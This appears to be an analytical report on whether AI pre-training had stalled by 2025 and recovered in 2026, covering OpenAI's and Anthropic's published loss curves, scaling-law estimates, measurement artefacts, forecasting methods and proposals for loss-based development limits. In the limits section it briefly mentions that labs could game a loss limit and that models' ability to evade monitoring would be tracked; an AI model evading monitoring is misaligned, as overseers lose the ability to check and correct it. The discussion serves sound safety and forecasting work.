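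Opus 4.7, a smaller Claude model released after Mythos Preview, continued the old Opus trend, according to a commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*. That would be surprising if Mythos had already made all of Anthropic's research much faster, but easy to explain if Mythos's advantage came from size. But the commenter adds that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 on text written by Mythos, a technique called distillation, and that Opus might have fallen behind the trend without it.

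Later Opus models improved faster, at almost 35 points a year by dprkay's estimate, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos class. Distillation could explain why they were catching up. If so, a large base model is useful both for its own answers and for training cheaper models. A lab might find an expensive pre-training run worthwhile even if few customers used the largest model.

The unreleased models are the best public evidence for a steeper trend. Without them, the scores fit a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, as thezvi concedes. The later internal models make that reading harder to maintain, because they kept improving after the jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. Rodriguez reports that the hidden evidence made METR take the doubling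 more seriously. This justifies giving METR's estimate more weight than the chart alone would, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

A third reading is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted the Mythos score to Epoch AI's scale and found that Claude had moved from well below OpenAI's models to slightly above them, without speeding up the industry as a whole. On that basis Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls Mythos "not actually far off trend". The disagreement may come partly from the tests in each index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (multi-step work with software tools), while mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch AI's index.

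But something must have caused the catching up, and a larger base model is a plausible cause. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that Mythos fits the old trend after accounting for its size and the time that had passed, and that the break is the renewed ability to increase size. If Ord is also right about the jump, Mythos is evidence that larger pre-training runs produce worthwhile gains again, even though he wrote in October 2025 that pre-training scaling had stalled. It isn't a controlled test, because Anthropic changed its methods as well as the size. A single jump also can't show how often a lab could afford to repeat it.

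## What does OpenAI's published pre-training loss show?

The losses OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 show that its base models barely improved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, and then improved quickly in 2026. This pattern is more consistent with OpenAI having stopped pushing pre-training than with pre-training having stopped working. But OpenAI plotted the losses against dates instead of training compute, so the chart can't show how much of the 2026 improvement came from larger training runs.

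### The published figures

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a chart of pre-training loss for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. All the losses were measured on one test set, a fixed snapshot of company code that OpenAI keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki wrote that he chose this data because OpenAI's researchers currently rely on it most to judge pre-training progress.

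His text gives only a few of the values. More come from a reply by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also published Anthropic's own loss curve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the OpenAI figures he used. Microsoft tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's data with OpenAI's permission. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced the resulting value in a statement quoted by thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

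| Model | Released | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 0.37 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 0.40 | OpenAI |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 0.40 | IT之家 |
| o1 | 2024 | about 0.904 | 0.40 | IT之家 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 0.42 | IT之家 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 0.41 | IT之家 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 2026 | 0.819 | 0.44 | thezvi |
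| OpenAI model used on open mathematics problems | 2026 | about 0.76 | 0.47 | OpenAI |

Suleyman said his model was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts that OpenAI model at roughly 0.82.

### How large is a fall from 0.91 to 0.76?

The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct token, so raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the geometric mean of those probabilities. That mean rose from 0.40 for GPT-4 to 0.47 for the model with a loss of 0.76.

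This seemingly small gain compounds over a passage because the probability a model gives to a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. For a typical passage of ten tokens, the newer model gives the correct text 4.5 times the probability GPT-4 did. For 100 tokens, the ratio is about 3.3 million.

Pachocki prefers to describe a language model as a compressor. A program that predicts text well can also store it in less space, because tokens it gave a high probability need few bits. An ideal compressor built on the model would need 1.31 bits per token of OpenAI's code at a loss of 0.91 and 1.10 bits at a loss of 0.76, which would make the compressed files about 16% smaller.

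### Three flat years and a steep one

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the loss, as Epoch AI had done for its capability index. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They excluded OpenAI's newest model, which is still unreleased, from the fit.

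Progress in the early years was less steady than the first line suggests. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, but o3's, two years later, was only about 0.01 lower than GPT-4's. Loss stayed nearly flat until GPT-5.2. thezvi concludes that, except for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. He dates the renewed improvement in pre-training to GPT-5.3.

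GPT-4o and o1 have equal losses, as expected if they share a base model. This also fits SemiAnalysis's belief that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on base models from the GPT-4o era. If SemiAnalysis is right, several points on the flat stretch reflect OpenAI's reuse of similar base models rather than separate attempts to lower the loss, so they provide little evidence of what a larger base model would have achieved.

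GPT-4.5 was the one much larger model OpenAI released in those years, and its loss was clearly lower. Loss rose again when OpenAI returned to smaller base models. This affects the size of the acceleration, because part of the fall in 2026 only returned loss to the level GPT-4.5 had reached in February 2025. If GPT-5.2's loss was close to o3's 0.902, that part was about a fifth of the fall from there to 0.76.

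Counting only new record lows avoids this problem. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the lowest loss fell by 0.034 in just under two years, or 0.017 a year. From GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76, it fell by 0.116 in at most 21 months, or at least 0.067 a year. By this measure, the loss fell about four times as fast after GPT-4.5 as before it.

The new records came late in that period. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, only matched GPT-4.5, according to thezvi. If GPT-5.5 was Spud, as seems likely, OpenAI's first new base model in a long time predicted code no better than GPT-4.5, released 14 months earlier. It may have been much cheaper to run, but OpenAI hasn't published either model's size. Most of the improvement beyond GPT-4.5 therefore appeared within about seven months, in a few models. This makes the fall hard to dismiss but leaves the new annual rate uncertain.

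### Models with the same loss can differ greatly

Kaplan compared the losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. IT之家 reports that the scores are for the fully trained models.

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's scores rose 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, with no visible change in the base model, and another 6.5 points from o1 to o3. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and neither model had reasoning training. The larger base model therefore brought a substantial gain, but reasoning brought a bigger one.

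Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, its improved version (informally called 3.6) scored 133, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, scored 140, but all three had almost the same pre-training loss. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore made large gains in 2024 and early 2025 with little or no progress in pre-training loss.

Pachocki, by contrast, claims that surprising new abilities come mainly from lowering pre-training loss. GPT-3.5 could converse fluently, GPT-4 could use a chain of thought productively, and models with a loss below 0.8 brought transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had tested its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and he writes that the groundbreaking results began when it switched to the model with a loss of 0.76.

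But thezvi points out that almost everything about these models improved over time, so lower loss and better mathematics would appear together even if one didn't cause the other. The model at 0.76 presumably also had newer reinforcement learning (RL) than its predecessors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked about the chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki himself says this wasn't clear in advance. So although the loss tracks progress in pre-training well, it is a poor predictor of what the next model will be able to do.

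### Why the loss doesn't reveal effective compute

It would be useful to translate the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 into effective compute. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues provides a formula. When a lab divides its compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as a power of compute:

L − E = K × C^(−ab/(a + b))

Here L is the loss, E the floor, C the compute and K a constant. With their published values of a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the exponent is 0.154. The increase in effective compute between the two models is then

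((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/0.154)

E is the only unknown in this expression. OpenAI doesn't know this floor for its code, so the table shows the results for several possible values. The last column uses Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, which give an exponent of 0.178.

| Assumed floor | GPT-4's distance from the floor | Distance at a loss of 0.76 | Increase in effective compute | With corrected constants |
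|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 3 times | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 6 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 19 times | 13 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 74 times | 41 times |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 3,500 times | 1,100 times |

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their exponent to general text using models far smaller than GPT-4, and loss on OpenAI's code may follow a different one. The loss floor can't be zero, but assuming it is gives a minimum for the growth in effective compute. If the exponent is roughly right, effective compute at least tripled.

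A higher floor also leaves less room for loss to fall. If the floor is 0.3, the model at 0.76 still has three-quarters of GPT-4's removable loss left to remove. If the floor is 0.7, the model has already removed more than 70% of that loss, and loss can fall by at most another 0.06 however much compute OpenAI adds. The shape of the curve so far doesn't show which floor is right, because a large enough increase in compute or efficiency could produce the same steep fall even close to the floor.

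Either hardware or better methods could have supplied most of the increases in the table. A one-gigawatt site in 2026 can train a model with about 155 times GPT-4's compute in three months. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, better methods alone would have multiplied effective compute by about 45 between March 2023 and November 2026. The loss OpenAI has reached is therefore unsurprising unless the floor is very high. It is more surprising that so much of the improvement came in one year. One explanation is that chips and methods kept improving throughout, but OpenAI used the gains for reasoning and cheaper models until it trained new base models in 2026.

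From the compute and loss of several models trained with the same methods, outsiders could estimate the loss floor and check whether the newest models lie on the same scaling curve as the older ones.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is under a third of the outside estimate for GPT-4.5. His statement makes Nesov's guess of 1.3 × 10^27 for Mythos 5 look doubtful, though Mythos 5 could be an exception. It also means that a lab can reach the frontier with much better models without using a record amount of compute. If OpenAI's methods improved as much as Anthropic's, larger training runs may explain only part of the fall in OpenAI's loss.

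### Could the sudden fall be an artefact?

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, according to thezvi, who thinks this is possible but doubts it. Several features of the test could distort the curve, though not all in the same direction.

Chance is unlikely to explain a fall this large, even though the test set is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Every model predicts the same tokens, so a hard passage raises all their losses together and has less effect on the difference between them. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 0.5 across tokens, the average difference over only 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.005, compared with a fall of about 0.14 since o3. Tokens in the same file aren't independent, so the true error would be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to explain the fall.

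Using a small set from one company is a bigger problem if the set doesn't represent other text well. OpenAI's code has its own style, libraries and conventions, so a model could get much better at predicting that kind of code while improving less on text about history or law.

#### The change of tokenizer

thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, while GPT-4o introduced o200k, which has about twice as many possible tokens. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same file into fewer, longer tokens. Each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole file equally well.

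If the losses weren't corrected for the change of tokenizer, progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would look too small. For example, if the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale. The tokenizer change could therefore explain part of the flat stretch, but not the fall in 2026, which came two years later.

The floor's value matters most for judging GPT-4.5. According to the formula above, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute should still have about 70% of the gap between GPT-4's loss and the floor. GPT-4's loss was 0.91, so GPT-4.5 should have reached 0.79 if the floor is 0.5. The floor can't be higher than 0.76, because a later model has reached that loss. Even with a floor of 0.76, GPT-4.5 should have reached 0.865, but its actual loss was 0.876.

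These figures suggest but don't establish that GPT-4.5 missed its projected loss. The tenfold increase is an outside estimate, and the exponent comes from other data. If the new tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 10% fewer tokens, GPT-4.5's loss would be 0.79 on GPT-4's scale, which is what the formula predicts for a floor of 0.5. If the shortfall is real, the figures are the first numerical sign that a large model fell short of the scaling law, and they would fit the reports that OpenAI later fixed faults in its pre-training.

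Suleyman proposes measuring bits per byte in future, which removes the problem:

bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × 0.693)

The number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts the result to bits. If tokens in OpenAI's code average four bytes, MAI-2 Base's loss is about 0.30 bits per byte. He says both companies use the same tokenizer, so his comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't need this conversion.

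#### More code in the training data

OpenAI's newer models may also predict code better because their training data changed. As coding tools became more important to its business, the company had good reason to include more code and choose it more carefully. A model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's codebase better, even if it hasn't improved at anything else. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor measure of general ability for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data they were trained on.

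Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with different combinations of public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Because the training text varied, they judged the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of their loss on a fixed dataset. They found that better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, about 30 million times fewer than the estimate for GPT-4.5, so the exact factors may not apply to frontier labs.

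This result means that OpenAI's curve is an unreliable measure of general progress, because it tracks loss on only one kind of text and data can change a model so much. But better data is also a real way to improve pre-training. If OpenAI found text that makes its models better at many tasks, the fall in loss reflects a real improvement, whether or not the models grew. The fall would be misleading only if most of the gain were confined to code that resembles the test.

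A related distortion could arise if the snapshot includes code written by OpenAI's own models, because newer models trained on similar output would predict that code more easily. Testing on older code or ordinary prose would show how large the effect is. Pachocki says comparing old and new models on general text would still be informative.

Anthropic's loss curve makes it unlikely that the recent steep fall in OpenAI's loss is purely an artefact. Anthropic measures loss on its own data, and its curve ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. Loss fell sharply with the November model, which also scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on capability, according to 机器之心. Kaplan warns that readers can compare only the shapes of the two labs' curves, not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A recent steep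 fall in both curves is harder to blame on one company's test set, although both labs may have moved towards training on more code.

Microsoft's result is weaker evidence on this question because it comes from the same test set. But it shows that a second company could reach a loss far below GPT-4.5's, so the recent improvement doesn't depend on methods only OpenAI knows.

#### Dates instead of compute

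Release dates can also exaggerate an acceleration. If two base models finished pre-training a year apart, and the lab released the older one after eight months and the newer one after two, their releases would be six months apart and the loss would seem to fall twice as fast as it did. Competition and faster post-training may have shortened the delay between pre-training and release in 2026, but OpenAI hasn't published when pre-training ended.

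This could explain some of the steepness, but not the fall itself. It also wouldn't change the order of events, in which a long period of little change was followed by several clearly better base models. That order matters more than the exact slope in judging whether pre-training had reached a lasting plateau.

### OpenAI's own explanation

Pachocki attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. He writes that automation played a smaller part, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He doesn't separate the effects of research and compute, so his account is consistent with much larger training runs, much better methods, or both.

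Pachocki expects AI to matter more soon. Deep-learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and he thinks AI could find many of them quickly, much as it solved open problems in mathematics. He considers similarly rapid advances in pre-training conceivable as early as 2027. Mathematics may be a misleading precedent, since a proof can often be checked without an experiment, while a new training method has to work in practice. Pachocki acknowledges that his field relies more on experiments.

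He is more cautious about the measurement, because the loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Progress would also appear to slow as the loss neared its unknown floor, even if the models kept becoming more capable. If OpenAI's curve flattens in the future, it will therefore be hard to tell whether progress has slowed or the loss is near its floor. The floor doesn't explain the flat stretch before 2026, because the later improvement proved that it was still some distance away.

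### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki published the figures partly to argue for limits on AI development, under which developers would agree not to go beyond a certain loss, or a similar measure, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where a model would typically give the correct token a probability of about one half. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, the loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five to six months, compared with roughly three years at the earlier rate.

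Kaplan welcomes the figures but sees three problems with using loss as a limit. A loss limit would stop GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. A lab could easily evade it by changing its training so that the measured loss gets worse but the model doesn't, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). And limiting only pre-training would encourage labs to put more effort into RL, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of teaching models unintended behaviour. He would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

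The debate has already affected pre-training. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Smaller research runs continued. OpenAI promised the same day to publish its loss regularly. If labs begin to delay runs or stop them at an agreed loss, their loss curves could flatten again for reasons unrelated to the limits of pre-training.

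## How can a forecaster tell a temporary plateau from a lasting one?

A plateau is temporary if more chips, better data or corrected training methods would end it, and lasting if larger pre-training runs would improve models little even with those changes. No frontier lab has published both the loss and the training compute of its current models, so forecasters have to combine weaker evidence, some of which would look the same in either case.

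### What each explanation predicts

A forecaster can treat the five meanings of a plateau as rival hypotheses. "Shortage" has two rows in the table because a lab that lacks good text behaves differently from one that lacks chips or money.

| Hypothesis | Base-model loss | Model size and price | Use of large clusters | Data purchases | Gains on tasks without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scaling law fails | Well above the projection at every lab | Labs try one larger model, then go back to smaller ones | Reinforcement learning (RL) and serving customers | No clear change | Small |
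| The loss falls but skills don't improve | As projected | Labs try one larger model, then go back to smaller ones | RL and serving customers | More expert work, less bulk text | Small despite the lower loss |
| Compute is worth more elsewhere | Flat while labs reuse base models, then falls as projected | Flat, then rising once RL becomes expensive | RL first, larger pre-training later | Mostly problems with checkable answers | Small until new base models arrive |
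| Good text runs short | Levels off unless labs find better data | Larger models bring little benefit | Labs have spare chips but don't start larger pre-training runs | Spending rises sharply | Mostly in subjects with new data |
| Chips or money run short | Falls in steps as new sites open | Rise in steps as new sites open | Larger runs start soon after sites open | No clear change | Arrive in steps |
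| Training runs go wrong | Above the projection at one lab, then catches up quickly | Delays, then a sudden return to larger models | Long runs that lead to no product | No clear change | Arrive quickly after the repair |

A plateau would last if the scaling law broke down, or if loss kept falling without improving the model's skills, unless researchers found a different way to pre-train. A shortage of text would cause a lasting plateau only if labs couldn't buy or generate substitutes. Competing uses for compute, a shortage of chips and faulty training runs cause temporary plateaus, though a shortage of money could last for years.

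A falling loss is evidence against a broken scaling law, but it doesn't show which temporary cause led to the plateau, because loss would fall under any of them. How labs use their clusters is better evidence of the cause. If labs lacked chips, larger pre-training runs should start soon after new sites open. If RL was simply a better use of compute, labs would put off larger runs even with chips to spare.

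tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an outside analysis, tests whether GPT-4.5's benchmark scores fell short of what its pre-training compute would predict. It fits scores to pre-training compute for eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months and which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the projection, assuming it used ten times GPT-4's compute. This counts against the two most pessimistic rows of the table. However, the test applies a trend from Meta's models to OpenAI's, and GPT-4.5's estimated compute is about eight times that of the largest Llama 3 model. GPT-4.5's loss on OpenAI's code is also slight evidence of a shortfall.

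OpenAI's history probably combines several rows of the table. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 with Spud and applied two years of research at once. By then it also had far more chips than its earlier runs used. gw guesses that five to six months separate Spud from the model behind OpenAI's mathematics results. That is enough time for a very large run, which outsiders usually expect to take three to four months.

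If gw is right, the steep fall in OpenAI's loss was a one-time recovery. The loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, while Cotra and Denain measured a fall of 0.156 a year for 2026. Starting from November 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 around May 2028 at the average rate and around April 2027 at the recent one. Its losses in 2027 should therefore help show whether the steep fall was a recovery or a lasting change of pace.

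### How late and how misleading is each sign?

| Sign | When outsiders see it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower base-model loss | When a lab chooses to publish, which took 44 months for GPT-4 | Training data closer to the test, or a different tokenizer |
| Higher price | On the day of release | A shortage of chips, costlier hardware or a higher profit margin |
| More parameters | Rarely, for closed models | A sparser design that uses few of them for each token |
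| Larger clusters | Up to two years before a site opens | Growing demand from customers, or more RL |
| More data purchases | When a partner announces a deal, if at all | A legal settlement, or content for a search product |
| Better scores without reasoning | Within days of release | Training on text written by reasoning models |

The loss gives a lab an earlier sign than it gives outsiders, who usually see the finished model first. Kaplan writes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, before they have done any RL. A low loss doesn't make a model's statements true, as Google DeepMind researchers point out in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

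Price is the quickest sign of a larger model but one of the weakest. It is more useful when combined with a sign that is unreliable for different reasons. For example, a chip shortage could raise a model's price but wouldn't lower its loss, so a higher price and a lower loss together are better evidence of a larger model than either alone.

Scores without reasoning are becoming harder to find, because labs now release few models that answer without it.

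### How did earlier predictions turn out?

In September 2025 Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, labs could increase RL compute tenfold every four months, but Epoch AI thought this pace couldn't last much more than a year, since RL would soon take up too much of the training budget. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI expected these changes to return training compute to its old growth trend, "though perhaps not for long".

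OpenAI has since reached GPT-6.2, but nobody can score the forecast without a compute figure for GPT-6, even with a lower loss or a better benchmark score. McCandlish said people often overestimate the compute behind Claude models, according to 机器之心. Epoch AI also warned that the answer depends on what counts as training compute. For example, if a large model writes training text for a smaller one, a forecaster could count the large model's training or leave it out.

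The claims of 2024 and 2025 that pre-training was finished described the present better than they predicted the future. Sutskever said in November 2024 that results had plateaued, and OpenAI's loss did stay almost flat until GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. His statement was wrong only if read as a forecast that the plateau would last. A month later he predicted that pre-training "as we know it" would end, but he gave no date, and people can disagree about whether training on rewritten text already fulfils the prediction. Marcus claimed in February 2025 that pure scaling had hit a wall. That claim is also unsettled, because nobody outside the labs knows how much of the progress in 2026 came from scale.

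The opposite prediction, that the 2025 slowdown was a pause, has done better so far. Transformer described it that way and quoted a former OpenAI researcher, Rohan Pandey, who wanted people to wait for the new data centres before declaring pre-training over. OpenAI and Anthropic have since trained new base models, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed that its runs are larger. In the same article, Josh You forecast that no new pre-training run of 10^27 operations would appear until 2027. Checking that forecast will require compute figures that labs may never publish.

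In 2025, *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* advised people to lengthen their AI timelines if they believed that pre-training had stalled and had expected human-level AI soon mainly because of pre-training. It acknowledged that better algorithms and longer reasoning should offset part of the change. One commenter replied that pre-training only has to scale until base models and RL together can automate AI research.

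No one can conclusively judge the advice until human-level AI arrives or clearly fails to. But Epoch AI's capability index kept rising quickly while OpenAI's loss was flat, so a forecaster who correctly noticed the stall in 2025 and expected much slower progress over the next year would have been wrong.

*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* predicted that regulation of land and energy, along with long building times, would slow the growth in chips. It expected capabilities to then grow more slowly, mostly through better software, unless GPT-5 could do research. Software does seem to have mattered a great deal, but neither construction nor benchmark progress had slowed by late 2026.

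Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that models' time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of compute. That period does not end for another year.

| Prediction | Made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: GPT-6 will use more training compute than GPT-4.5 | September 2025 | Unknown, without a compute figure |
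| Sutskever: results have plateaued | November 2024 | Right about OpenAI's loss at the time, wrong if he meant it would last |
| Sutskever: pre-training as we know it will end | December 2024 | No date, so impossible to score |
| Marcus: pure scaling has hit a wall | February 2025 | Open |
| Transformer: a pause, not a halt | 2025 | Right about new base models, unconfirmed about larger runs |
| You: no new run of 10^27 operations until 2027 | 2025 | No confirmed exception |
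| *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*: lengthen timelines | 2025 | Too early to score, but progress continued during the stall |
| *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*: slower progress | Before GPT-5 | Wrong so far about the pace |
| *METR Time Horizons*: slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | Early 2026 | Not yet due |

### A worked example

*How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* bases its advice on Bayesian reasoning, which sets out how far new evidence should change a belief. According to the essay, if a result would move a forecaster by some amount, the opposite result should move them equally far the other way. That is true only if the two results were equally likely beforehand. The general rule is that the expected change must be zero:

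P(E) × (rise if E happens) = P(not E) × (fall if E doesn't happen)

Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that GPT-4.5 would be impressive, and would have become 2 percentage points more confident in scaling if it was. When the model disappointed, that forecaster should have become 18 points less confident. A forecaster who had expected the disappointment should have lost much less confidence.

The same reasoning applies to the evidence of 2026. The following example is illustrative and uses invented probabilities. In mid-2025, a forecaster gives even odds to two hypotheses: the plateau has a temporary cause, or it is lasting. The forecaster also writes down how likely two events would be by the end of 2026:

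| Event | If the plateau is temporary | If it is lasting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs ship larger models | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| The loss falls faster than before | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |

Both events happen. If they are independent under each hypothesis, the forecaster multiplies the starting odds by both ratios:

1 × (0.7/0.3) × (0.5/0.1) = 11.7

Odds of 11.7 to 1 mean a probability of 11.7/12.7, or 92%, that the plateau was temporary.

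But the two events aren't independent, because a lab that ships a larger model has probably also lowered its loss. The second ratio should therefore compare the chances of a faster fall in loss given that larger models have shipped. If those chances are 0.6 for a temporary plateau and 0.3 for a lasting one, the ratio is only 2. The odds of a temporary plateau become 4.7 to 1, and its probability falls to 82%.

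The starting belief matters too:

| Probability of "temporary" in mid-2025 | After both events, if independent | After both events, if they overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 61% |
| 50% | 92% | 82% |
| 75% | 97% | 93% |

The 0.1 is the figure most open to dispute, because OpenAI's loss could also fall faster during a lasting plateau if the company trained on more code or if AI helped its researchers find better methods. A forecaster who thinks a faster fall was equally likely under both hypotheses should ignore it. The evidence from larger models alone would then raise the probability from 50% to 70%.

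A forecaster could accept the 92% probability that this plateau was temporary and still expect pre-training to slow again around 2028 because labs run short of money.

### What else could move the signs?

Labs also paused training for safety in 2026, and from outside, such a pause can look like a plateau. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that in August OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on models intended for release, and that its largest planned frontier run was still on hold when it announced the pause. A pause in RL should slow gains in reasoning without affecting the base model's loss, so a forecaster with data on both could recognise it.

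A delay in pre-training, such as Anthropic's postponement of its next flagship run by at least six weeks, directly affects the loss. A lab improving at OpenAI's 2026 pace lowers its loss by about 0.018 in six weeks, roughly as much as OpenAI did in ten months at its earlier pace. A forecaster who ignored the delay could mistake it for a slowdown.

Outsiders can't check the reason for such a delay, or even the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date in November or will see the run begin. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so the author believes Anthropic did move something. A lab could still give safety as the reason when it also had technical problems. A pause is more credible as an explanation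 if the lab announced it before any disappointing result.

Unreleased models create the opposite problem, because public charts can miss progress that has already happened. Amodei said Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. A chart based on general release dates would show that progress about four months late. Forecasters should keep released and internal models in separate series, since adding internal models only at the end of a chart makes the latest progress look faster than it was.

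Secrecy also makes the available evidence unrepresentative. A lab with a steeply falling loss has more reason to publish its curve than a lab with a flat one. But silence doesn't prove bad results. thezvi thought that securities law might keep Anthropic from publishing its losses until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ended, but Kaplan published them on 4 December. Access to a lab's private evidence doesn't always resolve the uncertainty either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

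AI-assisted research is the hardest influence to separate from scale, because better methods can lower the loss without a larger training run. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI-assisted research. But according to Infobae, METR also says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, so both accounts can be right only if the extra inputs went elsewhere, for example into experiments or data.

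Some forecasters underestimated the effect of AI on research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that, though not all of the acceleration comes from AI.

If AI-assisted research explains most of the recent fall in loss, models could improve quickly even while larger training runs still improve them little. The plateau in AI capabilities would then be over, but the returns to compute would still be low.

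### Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Even a real recovery in pre-training may change everyday work less than benchmarks suggest. Naam compared benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on how well AI handles the labs' own research tasks. He found that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools.

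Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons were about six hours for Google's model, or 41 times as long, and about nine hours for OpenAI's, or 33 times as long. Part of this gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of about three to four times.

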